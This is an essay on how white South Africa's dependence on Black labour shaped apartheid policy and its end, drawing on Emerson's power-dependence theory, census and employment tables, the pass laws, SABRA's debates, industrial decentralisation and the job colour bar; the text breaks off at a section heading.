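# The End of Apartheid and the Leverage of an Economically Indispensable Majority

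## Apartheid and the labor it relied on

Apartheid (Afrikaans for "apartness") was the system of racial law under which South Africa's white minority governed the country from 1948 until the first election open to all adults, in April 1994. Before 1948, white governments had already reserved most of the land and nearly all of the votes for whites. The National Party (NP), the Afrikaner nationalist party that won the 1948 election, went further and passed laws on where people could live, whom they could marry and which jobs they could hold. Black workers mined the gold, harvested the crops and cleaned the houses, and the whites who ran the country depended on them for much of their income while denying them the vote.

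From 1950 officials assigned every resident to a racial group. The *Population Census, 6th September, 1960* (South African Bureau of Statistics, 1968) uses the state's names for the four main groups: Whites, Coloureds, Asiatics and Bantu. "Bantu" meant Africans. "Asiatics" were mostly Indians, whose forebears the British had brought to the sugar plantations of Natal as indentured laborers. The Coloured population of the Cape descended from Dutch settlers and African women, and from slaves shipped from the Dutch East Indies (Cox, *South Africa in History's Shadow*, 2025). Opposition movements preferred to use "black" for everyone outside the white group, including Africans, Coloured people and Indians. Wood, in *Forging Democracy from Below*, describes this as a way of rejecting the state's manipulation of identities.

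Africans were by far the largest group. The economist John Knight's *Labour Supply in the South African Economy* (1977) gives the 1970 census count as 15.3 million, and Mhlongo's *Black Workers' Strikes in South Africa* puts the white population in 1971 at just under four million. Whites formed two language communities. Afrikaners, mainly of Dutch descent, were the NP's base, while English speakers owned most of the mines and the larger firms.

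The constitution of 1910 limited the vote almost entirely to whites. Cox describes the suffrage as whites-only, but in the Cape some African and Coloured men who passed property and literacy tests could also vote. Parliament moved the African voters to a separate roll in 1936 and the Coloured voters in 1956, the latter after a long constitutional fight. A United Nations report from the middle of that fight lists the Coloured franchise first among the racial questions then before Parliament. Once on a separate roll, each group could elect only a few white members to represent it, and by 1970 those seats were gone. In 1984 the government gave Coloured and Indian voters their own chambers of Parliament, with less power than the white one, but Africans still had no representation there. The government held that their political rights lay in the homelands, the reserves to which it assigned African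 citizenship.

Inside the white Parliament, the NP faced the United Party, which it had beaten in 1948, and a small liberal opposition. Horrell (1971), in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa*, records that the election of April 1970 was the first in which the NP also faced a challenge from its right, because hardliners had left to form the Herstigte Nasionale Party. A larger breakaway, the Conservative Party, followed in 1982.

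The African National Congress (ANC) was the main movement outside Parliament. It was allied with the South African Communist Party, which Cox calls the country's first non-racial political organization. Members of the two organizations set up an armed wing, Umkhonto we Sizwe (MK), in 1961. The Pan Africanist Congress, a smaller rival, had split from the ANC, and Inkatha was a Zulu-based party that ran the KwaZulu homeland. Two other organizations worked legally inside the country in the 1980s. The United Democratic Front (UDF) was an alliance of hundreds of local organizations, and the Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU) was the main federation of Black workers.

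The NP took office in 1948 and wrote its program into law over the next decade. In 1960 police killed 69 protesters at Sharpeville, and the government banned the ANC and the Pan Africanist Congress. By the mid-1960s most of their leaders were in prison or abroad. There was little open resistance until 1973, when Black workers in Durban went on strike in large numbers. In 1976 police shot schoolchildren in Soweto, and protest spread through the townships, the segregated Black suburbs. The government responded with repression and some reform, including legal recognition of African unions in 1979. Activists founded the UDF in 1983, and township residents rose up again in 1984. In 1985 unions formed COSATU, and the government suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. In 1986 the government declared a nationwide state of emergency and detained tens of thousands of people, but also repealed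 the pass laws. President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and released Nelson Mandela in February 1990. The ANC won the election of April 1994 after four years of negotiation, during which many people were killed.

### Who did the work around 1970

Knight compiled the 1970 census figures for African and white workers outside farming. The last column below shows Africans as a share of the two groups combined.

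| Sector, 1970 | African workers | White workers | African share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and quarrying | 605,000 | 63,000 | 91% |
| Manufacturing | 512,000 | 282,000 | 64% |
| Construction | 264,000 | 98,000 | 73% |
| Transport and communication | 140,000 | 165,000 | 46% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 35,000 | 144,000 | 19% |
| Domestic service | 748,000 | 1,000 | over 99% |
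| All non-farm work | 3,307,000 | 1,360,000 | 71% |

Knight's comparison leaves out Coloured and Indian workers, so these figures are not shares of the whole workforce. The omission matters most in manufacturing, which employed many of both. Census takers also missed many Africans, especially those living or working in the cities illegally, which partly offsets the omission. Factory owners reported 105,000 more African employees than the census did, and Knight thinks the census was probably wrong.

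The figures for farming are less certain. The census counted about 1,036,000 Africans in agriculture, forestry and fishing in the "white" areas. A separate agricultural census in 1969 gives 1.36 million, including casual workers, and Knight advises great caution with all of these numbers. Spro-cas' *Power, Privilege and Poverty* (1972), the report of an economics commission sponsored by South African church bodies, gives an older count by race. In 1963-64 white farmers had 635,000 regular African laborers, just under 100,000 Coloured laborers in the Cape and 6,700 Indian laborers in Natal. Africans were thus about six in seven of the total. Whites on the land were mostly owners and managers.

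On these figures, whites could not have done the work themselves. Filling the African jobs in mining alone would have taken more than four in ten of all the whites who worked outside farming, and Mhlongo's table for 1971 lists only 3,477 unemployed whites in the entire country. Alex Hepple, a former Labour member of Parliament, wrote in 1969 that without non-white labor South Africa's industry and trade "would grind to a halt". Wolpe, in *Class, race and the occupational structure*, quotes the line as typical of writers who attribute the whole pattern of jobs to race prejudice because they think whites were acting against their own economic interests.

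Gold mine owners needed cheap labor. In *The Economy and Poverty in the Twentieth Century in South Africa*, Nattrass and Seekings (2010) explain that because the price of gold was fixed and the ore was deep and low-grade, the pay of unskilled Black workers was the one cost the owners could control. They cite economic historian Charles Feinstein's calculation that doubling African miners' wages in the early twentieth century would have cut the mines' dividends and taxes by almost two-thirds. Between the wars, white miners earned roughly ten times what African miners did, so although an all-white mine was physically possible, no investor would have funded one.

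South Africa's official Year Book for 1934-35 called it "generally admitted" that the country's prosperity depended on a supply of cheap, unskilled non-European labor.

(Feinstein's sum fits gold mining before the Second World War better than it fits the economy of 1970. By mid-1971, according to Mhlongo, manufacturing alone produced 23.6 percent of national output, about as much as mining and farming together, and a factory owner could sometimes pass on a wage increase in a way that a gold producer could not.)

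### Dependence and power

Leverage is the ability to win concessions by withholding something that the other side needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. The American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave the idea a compact form. He thought it a mistake to treat power as something a person or group simply has. "X has power" is an empty statement until one adds over whom. His basic equation is:

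P(A over B) = D(B on A)

In words, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Power here means the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls with B's chances of getting it elsewhere. Emerson insisted on counting the cost of the alternatives. White miners were paid ten times the wage of African miners, so being able to hire them barely reduced the owners' dependence on African labor. Emerson left how need and alternatives combine as an empirical question, so the equation gives the direction of a shift in power but not its size.

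The equation for the other direction is P(B over A) = D(A on B), and the party that depends less has the advantage. African workers depended heavily on their employers, in large part because of the law. The Land Act of 1913, Cox writes, stopped Africans from owning or leasing land outside reserves that covered barely a tenth of the country, so fewer and fewer of them could live by farming for themselves. The pass laws tied an African's presence in a "white" area to documents and usually to a job. Wood notes that bosses and officials used them to banish workers fired for shirking or for union activism. A man gained little by quitting one mine for another, because the mining houses acted together through their Chamber of Mines, which capped the average wage that any mine could pay its African workers.

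Individual workers were easy to replace. The Chamber recruited across the whole of southern Africa, so a mine that dismissed one man could send for another. Spro-cas lists the constant possibility of replacement among the forces that held unskilled wages down, and attributes it to rapid population growth. But nobody could have found, housed and trained replacements for all 605,000 African mineworkers at once, and the mines would have stood idle in the meantime. The workers were collectively indispensable, meaning that employers could not replace the group as a whole even though they could replace any member of it.

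Workers can do vital work and still have little power if they are easy to replace. Emerson used baseball to illustrate the role of scarcity, asking whether a team values its pitcher above its center fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find. He thought scarcity was the main reason. African gold miners did vital work, but replacements were available. The pay record supports this explanation. Spro-cas cites an estimate that Black gold miners in 1969 earned no more in real terms than Black miners had in 1911, and possibly slightly less. Over about the same period, the ratio of white to Black incomes on the mines doubled from 9:1 to 18:1. The mines' dependence on Black workers as a group did not, on its own, raise those workers' real wages for nearly sixty years.

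The workers lacked organization. Emerson lists four changes that can even up an unbalanced relation. The weaker party can come to want less from the stronger, or it can find what it wants elsewhere. The stronger party can come to value the weaker one more. Or the weaker parties can combine and deal with the stronger as a single actor, which deprives it of alternatives. Emerson's historical example of this last change is the "collectivization of labor". An employer can replace one dissatisfied miner with any of thousands of others, but not if they all walk out together, provided that the strikers hold out and the employer cannot bring in outsiders. Those conditions are hard to meet when the police can arrest the organizers and a sacked worker can lose the right to stay in town.

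The same reasoning also explains how employers can gain power over workers. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with. When a third moves into the neighborhood and befriends one of them, the child with the new friend slowly comes to dominate the other, who has done nothing different. Substitution, the replacement of a group's labor with machines, other workers or the rulers' own work, weakens a workforce in the same way.

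A strike could push an employer to raise wages, but only the government could extend the vote, and it answered to white voters. Wood points out that the South African state was fairly independent of business, since it promoted Afrikaner interests at the expense of a mostly English economic elite. For Black labor to end white rule, the losses it caused had to affect politicians through lower tax revenue, lobbying by business leaders, or lower living standards for white voters.

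Dependence on Black labor may have ended white rule, or it may have been one condition among several. Officials acknowledged the dependence in print in the 1930s, and white rule lasted another sixty years, so dependence alone did not end it quickly. Perhaps Black workers took that long to turn their indispensability into leverage. Or perhaps other pressures, such as guerrilla war, township revolt, foreign bankers or the end of the Cold War, moved a government that could have tolerated the strikes. Power in Emerson's sense is a potential that becomes visible when someone makes a demand the other side wants to refuse. To judge labor's role, we therefore need to know which demands Black South Africans made, when they made them, and what the government gave up afterwards. If labor was decisive, the large concessions should follow strikes and labor shortages, and they should include the vote as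 well as wages.

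## Using Black labor while denying citizenship, 1948 to 1976

In much of the Americas, European settlers displaced the people they conquered and brought in slaves or immigrants to do the work. Beinart and Dubow (1995) point out in *Segregation and Apartheid in Twentieth-Century South Africa* that South Africa's settlers only partly displaced the people they conquered. Most of the workers on their farms and in their mines were African. White governments therefore had a lasting problem, because they wanted Africans to work in the towns without becoming townspeople who could claim a say in government.

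The sociologist Michael Savage (1984), in *Pass Laws and the Disorganization and Reorganization of the African Population*, distinguishes the "inclusionary" need for cheap labor from the "exclusionary" need for political security. The pass laws had to serve both. Slaves in the Cape carried passes from 1760, but the principle behind the twentieth-century version comes from a commission on local government in the early 1920s under Colonel Stallard. The commission held that Africans should leave the towns when they "cease to minister to the needs of the white man".

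Governments applied Stallard's principle loosely when they were short of workers. As factories boomed during the Second World War, officials suspended influx control in many places, including the gold-mining belt around Johannesburg, and prosecutions fell. In 1948 another official commission, under Judge Henry Fagan, concluded that total segregation was impractical and that the government should encourage African workers to settle in the towns. The National Party won the election that year and returned to Stallard's principle.

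### From the reserve to the city and back

A hypothetical example shows the real rules that a twenty-five-year-old man living in Lebowa, a homeland in the northern Transvaal, had to follow in 1969.

He cannot lawfully take a bus to Johannesburg and ask for work at a factory. He has to register at a labor bureau near his home and wait for an employer's request for workers to reach it. In *State Against the Market in South Africa*, the political scientist Stanley Greenberg describes such bureaus in the early 1980s. In some months, the bureau at Motetsi in Lebowa received no requests. When one arrived, the clerk rang a bell, and on a Monday two or three hundred people would line up. The line was probably shorter in 1969, when unemployment was much lower.

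If a clerk picked a man for work, he got a contract for at most one year, and an official entered it in his reference book, the pass that every African adult had to carry. He traveled alone. Since 1964 the government had barred African women from entering the towns without a short visitor's permit or a labor contract of their own.

Section 10 of the Urban Areas Act, as Parliament amended it in 1952, allowed some Africans to stay in towns. A factory worker who was born in Soweto, the large African township outside Johannesburg, and had always lived there had this right. So did Africans who had worked in a town for one employer for ten years or lived there lawfully for fifteen. The wives and dependent children of men who qualified could also stay. Other Africans could stay for 72 hours, or for fourteen days with permission to look for work. If they found a job, they could stay only as long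 as it lasted.

A worker might hope to qualify by working for the same firm for ten years. Regulations of 1968 prevented this by ending his contract within the year and requiring him to go home to renew it, so his employment never counted as continuous in law, however long he worked there.

Then he loses the job, and with it his permission to be in Johannesburg. If he stays to look for another, any policeman who asks for his book can arrest him. A court fines or jails him, or an official "endorses him out", which means ordering him to leave. Back in Lebowa he joins the line at the bureau again, and his relatives have to feed him while he waits. His old employer must file a new request to rehire him.

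The government intended relatives to feed an African worker who had lost his job. In 1967 the head of the department that administered Africans sent officials a circular about "non-productive Bantu", which he said included the old, the disabled, widows and women with dependent children. He instructed officials to do everything possible to settle them in the homelands. Savage quotes a worker who said of losing a job, "the cities are pushing you into the countryside to die."

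The man from Soweto was safer, though less so each year. *The Origins and Subsequent Development of Administration Boards* (Humphries, 1983), a study of how the government ran the townships, shows how Parliament weakened the protections of section 10 in 1964. Officials could now remove even a man born in the town as "idle" if he turned down three jobs from the labor bureau or lost two jobs within six months through his own fault. M. C. Botha, the deputy minister in charge, told Parliament that qualified Africans had nothing to fear as long as they were not work-shy, undesirable or "superfluous".

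The government's last step was to deny Africans South African citizenship. A 1970 law made every African a citizen of a homeland, including people who had never seen the one assigned to them. When the Transkei became independent in 1976, a status almost no one but the South African government recognized, its citizens became foreigners in South Africa. In 1981 officials used an ordinary immigration law to deport 3,666 people from Cape Town to the Transkei without going to court. Under a 1978 amendment, children born after their homeland's independence could never acquire permanent urban rights, so section 10 would eventually cover no one, even if it was never repealed. Officials sometimes put people in a homeland by redrawing its boundary. In 1977 they moved the KwaZulu boundary to take in KwaMashu, a Durban township of 200,000, whose residents went on commuting to work in Durban.

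### Seventeen million prosecutions

Using police reports and parliamentary answers, Savage counted 17,252,146 pass-law prosecutions from 1916 to 1982. A person prosecuted three times is counted three times in this total.

| Period | Prosecutions per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1916–1920 | 32,400 | 89 |
| 1936–1940 | 150,500 | 412 |
| 1941–1945 | 147,000 | 403 |
| 1951–1955 | 324,900 | 890 |
| 1965/6–1969/70 | 621,600 | 1,703 |
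| 1975/6–1979/80 | 299,100 | 819 |

Cases peaked at 693,661 in 1967/8. In 1970 they still equaled 4.1 percent of the African population, including children. Savage treats such numbers as flawed and only a rough guide to scale, with good reason, because according to the minutes of a 1974 meeting, senior officials planned to "colour" some of the statistics to avoid bad publicity.

The government mostly did not relax its controls when the number of cases fell after 1968. From 1972 it sent many of the people it arrested to "aid centres", where officials dropped some cases and sent other people home. Savage estimates that this removed about 96,000 cases a year from the count. The government had also stopped building family housing for Africans in the towns, which kept people out without policing. The share of Africans living in the homelands rose from 39 percent in 1960 to 47 percent in 1970 and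 53 percent in 1980. Part of that rise came from mass removals and some from births.

Still, very large numbers of people broke the law with the help of willing employers. In 1981 the responsible minister put the African population of greater Cape Town at 199,600, of whom he thought 85,436 were there illegally. A 1979 calculation shows why people took the risk. Someone from Lebowa who worked illegally in Johannesburg for six months and spent the other six in jail would still earn 170 percent more than he could at home. Greenberg concludes that the control system kept growing because it kept failing, since each new barrier made the homelands poorer and so gave people more reason to get around it.

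The passes bound each worker more tightly to his employer, but they did not reduce employers' dependence on African workers as a group.

### Whether employers wanted this

Harold Wolpe, a South African Marxist sociologist, thought this arrangement had an economic purpose. White (2025), in *Articulations of kinship and capital in Southern African anthropology*, summarizes the argument of Wolpe's 1972 article *Capitalism and Cheap Labour-Power in South Africa*, which begins with Marx's account of wages. Employers who want workers in future years have to pay enough to keep the present ones alive and to raise the children who will replace them. If workers have no land, wages must cover all of that. But a migrant's family in the reserve still had a field and perhaps some cattle, so his wage could fall short of the family's needs by whatever the family produced. In a hypothetical case, if a family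 needed £100 a year and its plot yielded £30 worth of food, the mine could pay as little as £70.

The scheme works only if a man's plot is too small to live on, because otherwise he stays home. Plots in the reserves were that small, and the reserves became overcrowded. By the 1940s their farming was in steep decline, and more Africans were moving permanently to the towns, where a family had to buy everything it ate. Wolpe saw apartheid as the state's response. The state would prop up the reserves, control them more tightly and use force to keep labor cheap now that farming there did less to hold down wages.

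If he was right, business had a direct stake in denying Africans citizenship, because a citizen could have brought his family to town and demanded a wage that would feed them.

Wolpe's argument is weakest on the size of the subsidy from rural land. The economist Charles Simkins, whose estimates Greenberg reports, found that the reserves had supported no more than a third of their inhabitants at any time since 1918, and fewer than a fifth by 1960. On these estimates, the land played a modest role in the years when manufacturing grew fastest. Anthropologists working in Lesotho and the Transkei in the 1970s and 1980s objected that Wolpe treated rural households as if they were all alike. Some had cattle and fields while others had almost nothing, and a family with nothing got no subsidy from the land.

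In *Capitalism and Apartheid*, Merle Lipton took nearly the opposite view of manufacturers. Deborah Posel, who studied how influx control worked in the 1950s, summarizes and criticizes Lipton's case. According to Lipton, factories and shops did not need migrant labor and opposed the policy. She argues that migrants were unstable and inefficient, and that employers would rather have paid more for settled workers who produced more. Documents from business organizations provide evidence for this. In 1951 the Federated Chamber of Industries called the settled urban worker "more of an asset to production" than the migrant.

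But Posel also read the reports of municipal officials, which are full of employers asking for migrants. She explains that employers' preferences depended on the job. For machine operators, firms usually preferred townspeople, who had more schooling and did not leave every year to plow. For unskilled work, they preferred men from the country, who would accept lower pay and worse conditions and knew less about unions and wage regulations. Since 84 percent of Africans in manufacturing were still unskilled in 1960, officials mostly encountered the second preference.

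The government wanted to keep the urban population down, so labor bureaus were supposed to find jobs for all unemployed people already living in town before letting in anyone from outside. Many employers bypassed the bureaus, and only 38 percent of firms in a 1956 survey by the Federated Chamber used them at all. W. J. P. Carr, who ran Johannesburg's department for Africans, recalled "a constant argument every day of your life" with employers who insisted on rural workers and usually won.

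Posel's account is more convincing because it explains both the complaints and the requests for migrants. Employers used the cheap labor that the system provided and evaded the parts that got in their way. Neither practice gave them a reason to want Africans to vote. This could change, however, as factories came to need more trained workers. Skilled and semi-skilled workers made up 10.5 percent of Africans in manufacturing in 1936 and 16 percent in 1960.

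### "South Africa Can Do Without Native Labour"

Some Afrikaner nationalists thought they would be destroyed by this reliance on African workers. Their main forum was the South African Bureau of Racial Affairs (SABRA), which Afrikaner intellectuals launched at Stellenbosch in 1948 with close ties to the NP leadership. Lazar's *The Role of the South African Bureau of Racial Affairs (SABRA)* traces its quarrel with the government over the next thirteen years.

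In the first issue of SABRA's journal, a member named W. E. Barker attacked the ordinary version of segregation, under which the reserves would be a "dumping-ground for the used-up labour from the cities". The phrase fairly describes what the government then built. Barker thought this arrangement was immoral, and he and his allies also thought it could not last. F. J. Language, a municipal official, argued that combining political separation with economic integration was unjust and, in the long run, untenable. If whites kept drawing Africans into their economy, he reasoned, they would end up sharing first a society and then political power with them, so the only safe course was to stop using African labor.

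Barker said so outright in a July 1953 article called "South Africa Can Do Without Native Labour". He allowed at most fifty years for the change. The economist J. L. Sadie told SABRA's next congress that it might take a hundred years. Another delegate called such talk "fatal" and wanted the change completed in twenty to forty years. SABRA's chairman, G. B. A. Gerdener, said that whites would have to find a substitute for cheap labor in kitchens, on farms and in factories.

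SABRA wanted to do without African labor but was not very consistent about it. Its 1951 congress asked the government to set up labor bureaus, and in 1952 SABRA assured the public that nobody was planning a large or hurried withdrawal of African workers. One contributor to its journal admitted that the white way of life was "to a large extent based on cheap native labour".

Hendrik Verwoerd, who became minister of native affairs in 1950 and was prime minister from 1958 to 1966, answered those who wanted total separation by endorsing the ideal and postponing it. In 1954 he said the government had set the country on the road to total separation but need not arrive "in our time". Early in 1955 he told Parliament nobody had ever intended to remove Africans from white farms, homes and industries within any appreciable period. That August he told a party congress in Natal that total separation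 could take up to 300 years. A fellow minister, J. J. Fouché, had already told SABRA that attempting it immediately would be as disastrous as "a bicycle ride to the moon".

The government set up the Tomlinson Commission to study the reserves, and several prominent SABRA members sat on it. In its 1956 summary, the commission argued that the reserves could support a large African population only if they had a full economy of their own, with industry and services as well as farming. It asked the government to spend £104 million over ten years, allow white-owned firms to build factories in the reserves, and join the scattered pieces of land together.

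Verwoerd accepted the report "in principle" but rejected most of its proposals. He refused to let white industrialists into the reserves, so he struck out the £25 million meant for a development corporation. He thought the £34 million for farming assumed too much "spoonfeeding" and the £12 million for towns was more than they needed. He would not commit the government to any total. The state was also slow to buy land for the reserves. In 1953 it still had to buy about 2.76 million morgen (a morgen is roughly two acres) to complete them as a 1936 law had laid down, and it had acquired 233,000 in the previous three years. At that rate it would have taken about 35 years to finish.

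This episode also counts against Wolpe's argument. A government determined to preserve the farming that subsidized low wages should have readily accepted the money for it. The simpler reading is that the police and the pass office were sustaining the system by then, and Verwoerd saw no need to pay for better harvests, though he may have wanted the subsidy and hoped to get it for less.

He also had voters to think about. Lazar reviewed the business of NP provincial congresses in the 1950s and found that total separation rarely came up. The delegates wanted apartheid on buses and airplanes, in blood transfusions and at the dry cleaner's. A motion supporting Tomlinson, debated at the Cape congress of 1956, also called on the government to make Africans pay for their own development. In 1958, when clothing factories moved toward the reserves in search of cheaper African workers, leaders of the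 white garment workers' union complained that nearly 2,000 white workers in the Transvaal were out of work or on short time. The minister of labor, Jan de Klerk (father of F. W.), closed some of the factories. White workers would not accept even a small step toward separation if it cost them jobs.

Nic Olivier, the most outspoken of the visionaries, said in 1958 that anyone who thought whites had fifty or a hundred years was "living in a dream world". Verwoerd resigned from SABRA that year, and in 1961 his supporters voted Olivier and most of his allies off its executive.

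### The 1967 Physical Planning Act

The visionaries lost, but officials inside the government came to share their worry. Botha told a conference of municipal administrators in 1962 that industry could cut its urban African workforce by 10 percent, or about 280,000 people, without economic harm. In 1964 P. F. S. J. van Rensburg, the official in charge of African labor, gave the reason in an Afrikaans article in SABRA's journal, writing that a community that depends on others for its capital or labor risks eventually becoming subject to them. Emerson had published the same idea as an equation in 1962.

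Van Rensburg and Botha urged employers to mechanize. Botha's successor as deputy minister, Blaar Coetzee, cited as a model Vanderbijlpark, a steel town south of Johannesburg, where manufacturers employed one African for each white, compared with almost four on the West Rand. Humphries connects this campaign to the 1964 law on "superfluous" Africans, because if machines replaced many workers, officials would need the power to remove them from the towns, even those with section 10 rights.

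Urging achieved little, so the government turned to compulsion. The Physical Planning and Utilization of Resources Act (Government Gazette, 1967) required the planning minister's written approval before anyone established or extended a factory of the classes and in the areas that the government named. The homelands were exempt. The Act defined an extension as "any increase in the number of Bantu employees", so a manufacturer could install new machines or hire more whites without approval, but needed it to hire one more African. Offenders faced a fine of up to 200 rand, a year in prison or both, and the court could add a fine equal to whatever they had gained.

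Business organizations fought the bill, and the House of Assembly (1967) debated it in May. Sydney Emdin, of the opposition United Party, quoted Botha, by then a full minister, telling industrialists that those who stayed in the cities must limit their African employment to "the absolute minimum". Emdin also pointed out that the government's own Economic Advisory Council opposed compulsion. The planning minister replied, "It was only advice." An NP member, S. P. Botha, argued that the community's well-being ranked above economic law, and that the electorate had no faith in politicians who lived from day to day. Helen Suzman, the Progressive Party's only member of Parliament, observed that other countries moved factories toward the unemployed, while South Africa proposed to take people out of jobs they already had.

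The act slowed hiring in the cities and pushed some of it elsewhere. According to official figures collected in Gottschalk's *Industrial Decentralization, Jobs and Wages*, the government used the act to block about 92,000 jobs for Africans in the industrial centers between January 1968 and January 1976. Over almost the same period it created or assisted about 82,000 jobs in "border industries", factories on white-owned land next to the homelands. The minister of labor also boasted that by 1969 the government had prevented another 220,000 jobs by refusing to zone land for industry. Gottschalk cautions that some border jobs had moved from the cities, some would have appeared anyway, and some employers who were refused permission hired illegally.

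Even with perfect figures, the policy would not have answered van Rensburg's worry. A border factory depended on African labor just as a Johannesburg factory did, although its workers lived across the homeland boundary. Its labor was often cheaper, too. Around 1970, one border-industry job paid 29 percent of the Johannesburg wage for the same work.

Gottschalk thinks the policy suited the NP because no group in its coalition had to do the work Africans did or pay whites to do it. White artisans in the cities kept the jobs that law or agreement reserved for whites. Businessmen who put up with those restrictions could find cheaper labor and cheap credit near the homelands, and Afrikaner country towns got contracts and rising land prices.

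Replacing the workers with machines would have been expensive, and low wages gave employers little reason to do it. Posel notes that about 65 percent of factories had fewer than nine workers in 1953/54, and firms that small had trouble raising capital for machinery, while unskilled African labor was cheap and plentiful. The pass system kept that labor cheap, which worked against the mechanization van Rensburg wanted.

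### Orania

A few people eventually tried what Barker had proposed. In 1980 Verwoerd's son and his son-in-law, Carel Boshoff, helped found the Association of Orange Workers, which wanted Afrikaners to stop relying on Black labor. It bought property in Morgenzon, a town in the eastern Transvaal. By the mid-1990s Morgenzon had about 400 white and 6,000 Black residents.

Boshoff then tried again in a less populated area. In December 1990 he and about forty Afrikaner families bought Orania, a run-down settlement on the Orange River that the government had built for workers on an irrigation scheme. About 500 Black and Coloured people were still living there, and the government evicted them early in 1991. The first thirteen settlers moved in that April. Under Boshoff's rule of "own labor," Afrikaners would do all the work, including plowing, gardening and collecting the garbage.

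He considered Black majority rule unavoidable and white minority rule morally unjustifiable, so he wanted a smaller country in which Afrikaners would be the majority. He planned it for the semi-desert of the northwestern Cape, leaving out the mines and industries of the Transvaal. He conceded that moving there would mean a large economic sacrifice and that most Afrikaners might decline. He had hoped Orania would have 60,000 residents after fifteen years, but in 2025 it had 2,903.

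## White numbers, skill shortages and the end of job reservation

Orania's small population suggests that few whites wanted to do their own unskilled work. By the late 1960s there were also too few whites to fill the better jobs that law and custom reserved for them.

The white share of the population was about 21 percent at the censuses of 1946 and 1951, 19 percent in 1960 and 17 percent in 1970. Hermann Giliomee's *Surrender without Defeat* (1997) puts it at 15 percent by 1985. The 1991 census gives a higher figure of 16 percent because the government left out the four homelands it called independent. According to Stats SA, the national statistics office, census takers that year made controlled door-to-door visits to fewer than half of all households and estimated the population of some areas from the air. The first census after apartheid, in 1996, included the former homelands and put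 the white share at 11 percent.

African families were larger than white families. African women had more than seven children on average around 1960, and still had 3.5 in 1996. The government tried to raise the white birth rate and lower the black one. It gave tax breaks to white couples with many children, and in 1997 the health ministry admitted to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that family planning services had been "directed at controlling the size of the black population".

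The government also encouraged white immigration. In 1971 the minister of labor told Parliament to expect a surplus of 22,650 white workers in 1973. His forecast assumed net immigration of 31,600 people a year, of whom 14,450 would work. Without two years of these additional workers, he would have forecast a shortage.

The white population grew from 3.1 million in 1960 to 5.1 million in 1991, or about 1.6 percent a year. But until the mid-1970s the economy grew by about 5 percent a year, and factories needed more trained people as they mechanized. Economic growth therefore probably contributed at least as much as birth rates to the shortage of skilled workers.

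The falling white share mattered more directly to the government, which had to administer and police a growing African population. Apartheid needed many officials, and by the late 1970s more than a third of employed Afrikaners worked in the public sector. Pass offices hired white clerks and the army conscripted white men from the same small pool of workers that banks and factories drew on.

Giliomee points out that until about 1950 there were enough whites to fill every strategic post in politics, business and administration. White South Africans had never needed to create a free, semi-skilled class of mixed descent to fill the middle positions, as colonizers in northeastern Brazil had. Later, the state hired Africans for many of its own jobs. In *African Advancement Under Apartheid* (1995), the sociologist Owen Crankshaw found that from 1965 to 1990 Africans held about half of all rank-and-file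 security jobs, a category that includes soldiers, police, prison warders, firefighters and guards. Africans also worked as teachers and nurses in the segregated schools and hospitals.

### Section 77 and the rest of the color bar

The color bar was the set of laws, agreements and customs that kept the better jobs for whites. Its best-known part was section 77 of the Industrial Conciliation Act of 1956. *An Analysis of Labour Market Discrimination in Apartheid South Africa* (Timm and Thobe, 2024) explains that under this section the minister of labor appointed a tribunal, which could recommend reserving particular work for one race in any industry or occupation. The minister could then give the recommendation the force of law, even if employers and unions had agreed on something else.

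He used the power early on in the clothing industry, where he reserved four kinds of job for whites. Whites with more schooling were leaving for better work, so by then only 22 percent of clothing workers were still white, and the decree protected those who remained.

The minister could also grant exemptions. In 1972 these let 4,686 Black workers into reserved jobs, a tiny number compared with the 3.3 million Africans who worked outside farming.

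Formal decrees were a small part of the color bar. White unions also bargained for minimum wages high enough to price Black workers out, since an employer paying the white rate saved nothing by hiring Africans. Econ3x3's *Decades on, the labour distortions of apartheid persist* (2026), which compares the old decrees with recent payroll and tax records, reports that these minimum wages affected more industries and regions than any other restriction. In the building industry, a separate law barred African artisans from practicing their trades in "white" areas. In the metal industry, a closed shop reserved the top four of eight grades of manual work for union members. Employers who wanted to use Africans in better jobs therefore needed the consent of the white unions as well as the minister.

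### Splitting up the artisan's trade

Employers and unions agreed to divide the trades into smaller tasks. An artisan, such as a bricklayer or a fitter, had served an apprenticeship and could do every part of his trade. Employers separated the simpler, more repetitive parts, often with the help of new machines, and gave them to African "operators" at lower pay. The artisan kept the difficult parts and supervised. In 1972 the state railways let each artisan use up to four assistants, who could be African.

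In 1969 builders had first asked the government simply to open bricklaying and plastering, their two worst shortages, to Black workers. The government told them to recruit more whites. In 1971 it let Coloured men do this work around Johannesburg and Pretoria, and let fifteen contractors in Zululand use Africans. Many builders had not waited for permission. The Durban employers' association estimated in 1971 that about a third of the workers in jobs reserved for whites were Black. In 1975 employers and unions in the Transvaal and Durban signed agreements that broke up the building trades much further.

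The government's Manpower Surveys, which it took every two years, show the result in the building industry:

| Year | African semi-skilled | White semi-skilled | White artisans | Coloured artisans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 80,366 | 32,603 | 34,274 | 14,803 |
| 1975 | 131,450 | 31,172 | 33,676 | 25,425 |
| 1981 | 177,224 | 27,769 | 26,890 | 25,836 |
| 1985 | 177,415 | 18,912 | 16,818 | 24,332 |

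There were just over two African semi-skilled workers for each white artisan in 1969 and more than ten in 1985. The number of white apprentices fell from 3,346 to 1,922, which suggests that young whites were choosing other work.

The number of white artisans in the metal industry rose slightly, from 64,831 in 1969 to 70,746 in 1985, while the number of African semi-skilled workers grew more than sixfold, from 29,132 to 188,514.

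In 1970 the minister of labor accused the opposition of spreading "labour crisis" propaganda and told Parliament that white survival was worth more than "any temporary economic benefits". Two years later he was boasting that 290,000 Africans had jobs as semi-skilled workers and operators. But when asked whether employers could train Africans for skilled jobs, he answered, "Not in white South Africa", and added that they could not in the border areas either.

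Crankshaw describes the outcome as a "floating" color bar, meaning that Africans moved up into jobs that whites were leaving for better ones. The number of white artisans across all industries peaked at 228,000 in 1971 and then declined. Crankshaw finds no matching growth in white employment in less skilled work, apart from security jobs, and concludes that whites had moved up. Africans made up only 2 percent of artisans in the late 1970s but 19 percent by 1990, when they held 3 percent of managers' jobs.

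### Why whites gave up the semi-skilled jobs

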